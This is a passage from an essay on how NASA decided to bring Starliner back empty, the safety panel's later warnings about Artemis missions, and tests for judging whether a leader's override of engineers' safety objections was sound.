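Once Starliner had docked, NASA had to decide whether Wilmore and Williams should come home in it. Investigators interviewed 66 people about how it decided, and The Space Review's *We failed them* summarizes what they learned. Some felt that NASA had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had described the same reversal 38 years earlier. Interviewees also described yelling in meetings, and one said that opposing the favored position felt like "pushing a rock uphill".

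The station program, Boeing and NASA's commercial crew program (which managed the Starliner contract) had overlapping roles, so it was unclear who had the authority to decide. The meetings had no published agenda, so engineers felt they had to attend every one in case the decision about how the crew would return was made there.

Leaders of the commercial crew program and Boeing kept signaling that they were ready to bring the crew back in Starliner. Some interviewees thought that several of these leaders were used to the shuttle, whose crews had no refuge in orbit for most of its history and had to come home in the ship they went up in. Wilmore and Williams could wait for a SpaceX capsule instead. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) reproduces a passage in which the investigators wrote that NASA's technical authorities felt undervalued or ignored. It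 took a "governance intervention" to get more analysis done before the decision.

The formal dissent process was little help at this stage. The Space Review reported in 2024 that Russ DeLoach, NASA's safety chief, recalled there was nothing to dissent from yet. People in the meetings were discussing whether they had enough data, and most thought they needed more. A dissent process that begins only after a decision does not cover the weeks beforehand, when leaders can make their preference obvious and wear down the people who disagree.

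The cautious side prevailed, and NASA brought Starliner back empty in September 2024. Officials said the decision had been unanimous. During the descent another thruster failed, leaving only a single thruster to control movement in one direction. If it had failed too, anyone aboard would have died. It worked, so the astronauts would probably have survived the trip. They came home on the SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

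Steve Stich, who managed the commercial crew program, said in 2024 that the discussions had been tense but not heated. The investigators' account is more credible, because several people brought up the unprofessional behavior without being asked.

### Declaring a mishap

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, the outside group that Congress created after the Apollo fire, thought NASA could have avoided much of the confusion by declaring a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" soon after Starliner docked. A declaration would have made the safety office responsible for the investigation, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the panel, said that without one it was unclear for far too long who owned the risk and who could decide.

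A declaration would have put someone outside the commercial crew program in charge of finding out what was wrong with the thrusters. Columbia's engineers had lacked such a person. A declaration would not have given the safety office a veto over the crew's return.

NASA declared a Type A mishap, its most serious category, on 19 February 2026, about 20 months after the docking. It cited the loss of control near the station and the financial damage. The declaration put the event in the agency's mishap records but came too late to inform the decision about the crew.

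Jared Isaacman, who became administrator after the flight, said leadership had failed all the way up to Bill Nelson, the administrator at the time. Isaacman thought somebody at that level should have stepped in. He promised "leadership accountability" but gave few details. He also said NASA would not fly another crew on Starliner until it had understood and corrected the technical causes and fully qualified the propulsion system.

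The investigators also described prolonged schedule pressure. The program was within six months of a planned launch date for 41 months of the five years before the crewed flight. Isaacman said he did not want more "endless target launch dates".

### The safety panel's warnings in 2026

A week after NASA published the Starliner findings, the advisory panel released its annual report for 2025. It set out four principles for technical authority: independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards across programs, adequate resources, and lasting support from leaders. According to Military Aerospace's *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026), the panel worried that staff losses, leadership changes and uncertain budgets would make it harder for NASA to oversee its commercial partners.

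The panel also criticized NASA for developing crewed spacecraft under fixed-price contracts, which had blurred who was responsible for what and reduced NASA's technical oversight. Such contracts could weaken a technical authority even if nobody interfered with its independence, because its staff would know less about the hardware.

NASA's recommendations included a requirement to declare mishaps and close calls promptly. Isaacman welcomed the report and said NASA was already rebuilding its expertise, partly by converting contractor jobs to civil service positions. That might help with the staffing problem, but it would not by itself protect those employees from pressure to meet a launch date.

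The panel was more confident about Artemis II, a mission to send four astronauts around the Moon. The heat shield of the uncrewed Artemis I capsule had lost chunks of charred material on its return in 2022. In December 2024 NASA decided to keep the shield already fitted to the Artemis II capsule and change the reentry path. That decision was in one way harder than Griffin's, because he had been able to point to a refuge and a rescue ship, and a crew returning from the Moon has neither.

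In February 2026, before Artemis II launched, the panel said it had "confidence in NASA's disciplined handling of known technical risks" on the mission, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III*. The statement is useful evidence about how NASA reached its decisions because hindsight could not have influenced it. But the panel was judging the mission's known risks in general, not the heat shield in particular.

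The panel was much less happy about Artemis III, which was then the next mission and the first planned landing. The mission would have needed many things to work for the first time, including a new lander, new spacesuits and refueling in space. The panel called the plan high-risk and urged NASA to re-examine it. By October the panel was preparing a similar recommendation about Artemis IV, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026). The panel can repeat its advice, but NASA's administrator decides whether to follow it.

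### Signs of a sound override

A leader who overrules a safety objection may be right. Outsiders often cannot judge the hazard, but they can check whether a named person made the decision and gave written reasons, and whether the people who objected had a right to appeal and were protected.

Who will make the decision should be on record before the argument starts, so that people know whom they have to persuade. Everyone at the STS-121 review knew that Griffin would decide, but Starliner's engineers had to guess who would.

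Written reasons should include the decision's limits. Griffin accepted the old ramps for only a few flights. Hale already had a team working on three new designs and hoped to start putting one on tanks that fall, so anyone could later check whether NASA had kept to the plan. Lawrence Mulloy's waivers before Challenger had no such limit, and he issued a new one for each flight. The weakness of the STS-121 record is that so much of it consists of handwritten notes and answers at a press conference.

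An appeal should go to someone who has not yet taken a side. O'Connor explained that a dissent at a readiness review would normally lead to a second review at the agency level. But Griffin had attended the first review and formally accepted the risk there, so O'Connor had no one left at NASA to appeal to. The launch was still two weeks away, so Griffin could have asked the advisory panel for its opinion, which he would have been free to reject.

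Protection is the hardest of these to judge from outside. O'Connor and Scolese explained their votes to reporters four days after the review, and Scolese served as NASA's acting administrator for several months in 2009. But both were senior officials whom Griffin described as old friends, so their experience is weak evidence of how a junior engineer would be treated. During the Starliner debates, according to one person the investigators interviewed, people said, "Why bother? He’s driving in one direction and that’s what he wants." Those people kept quiet without being punished, so a rule against retaliation would not have helped. They needed a leader who listened to objections before stating his own preference.
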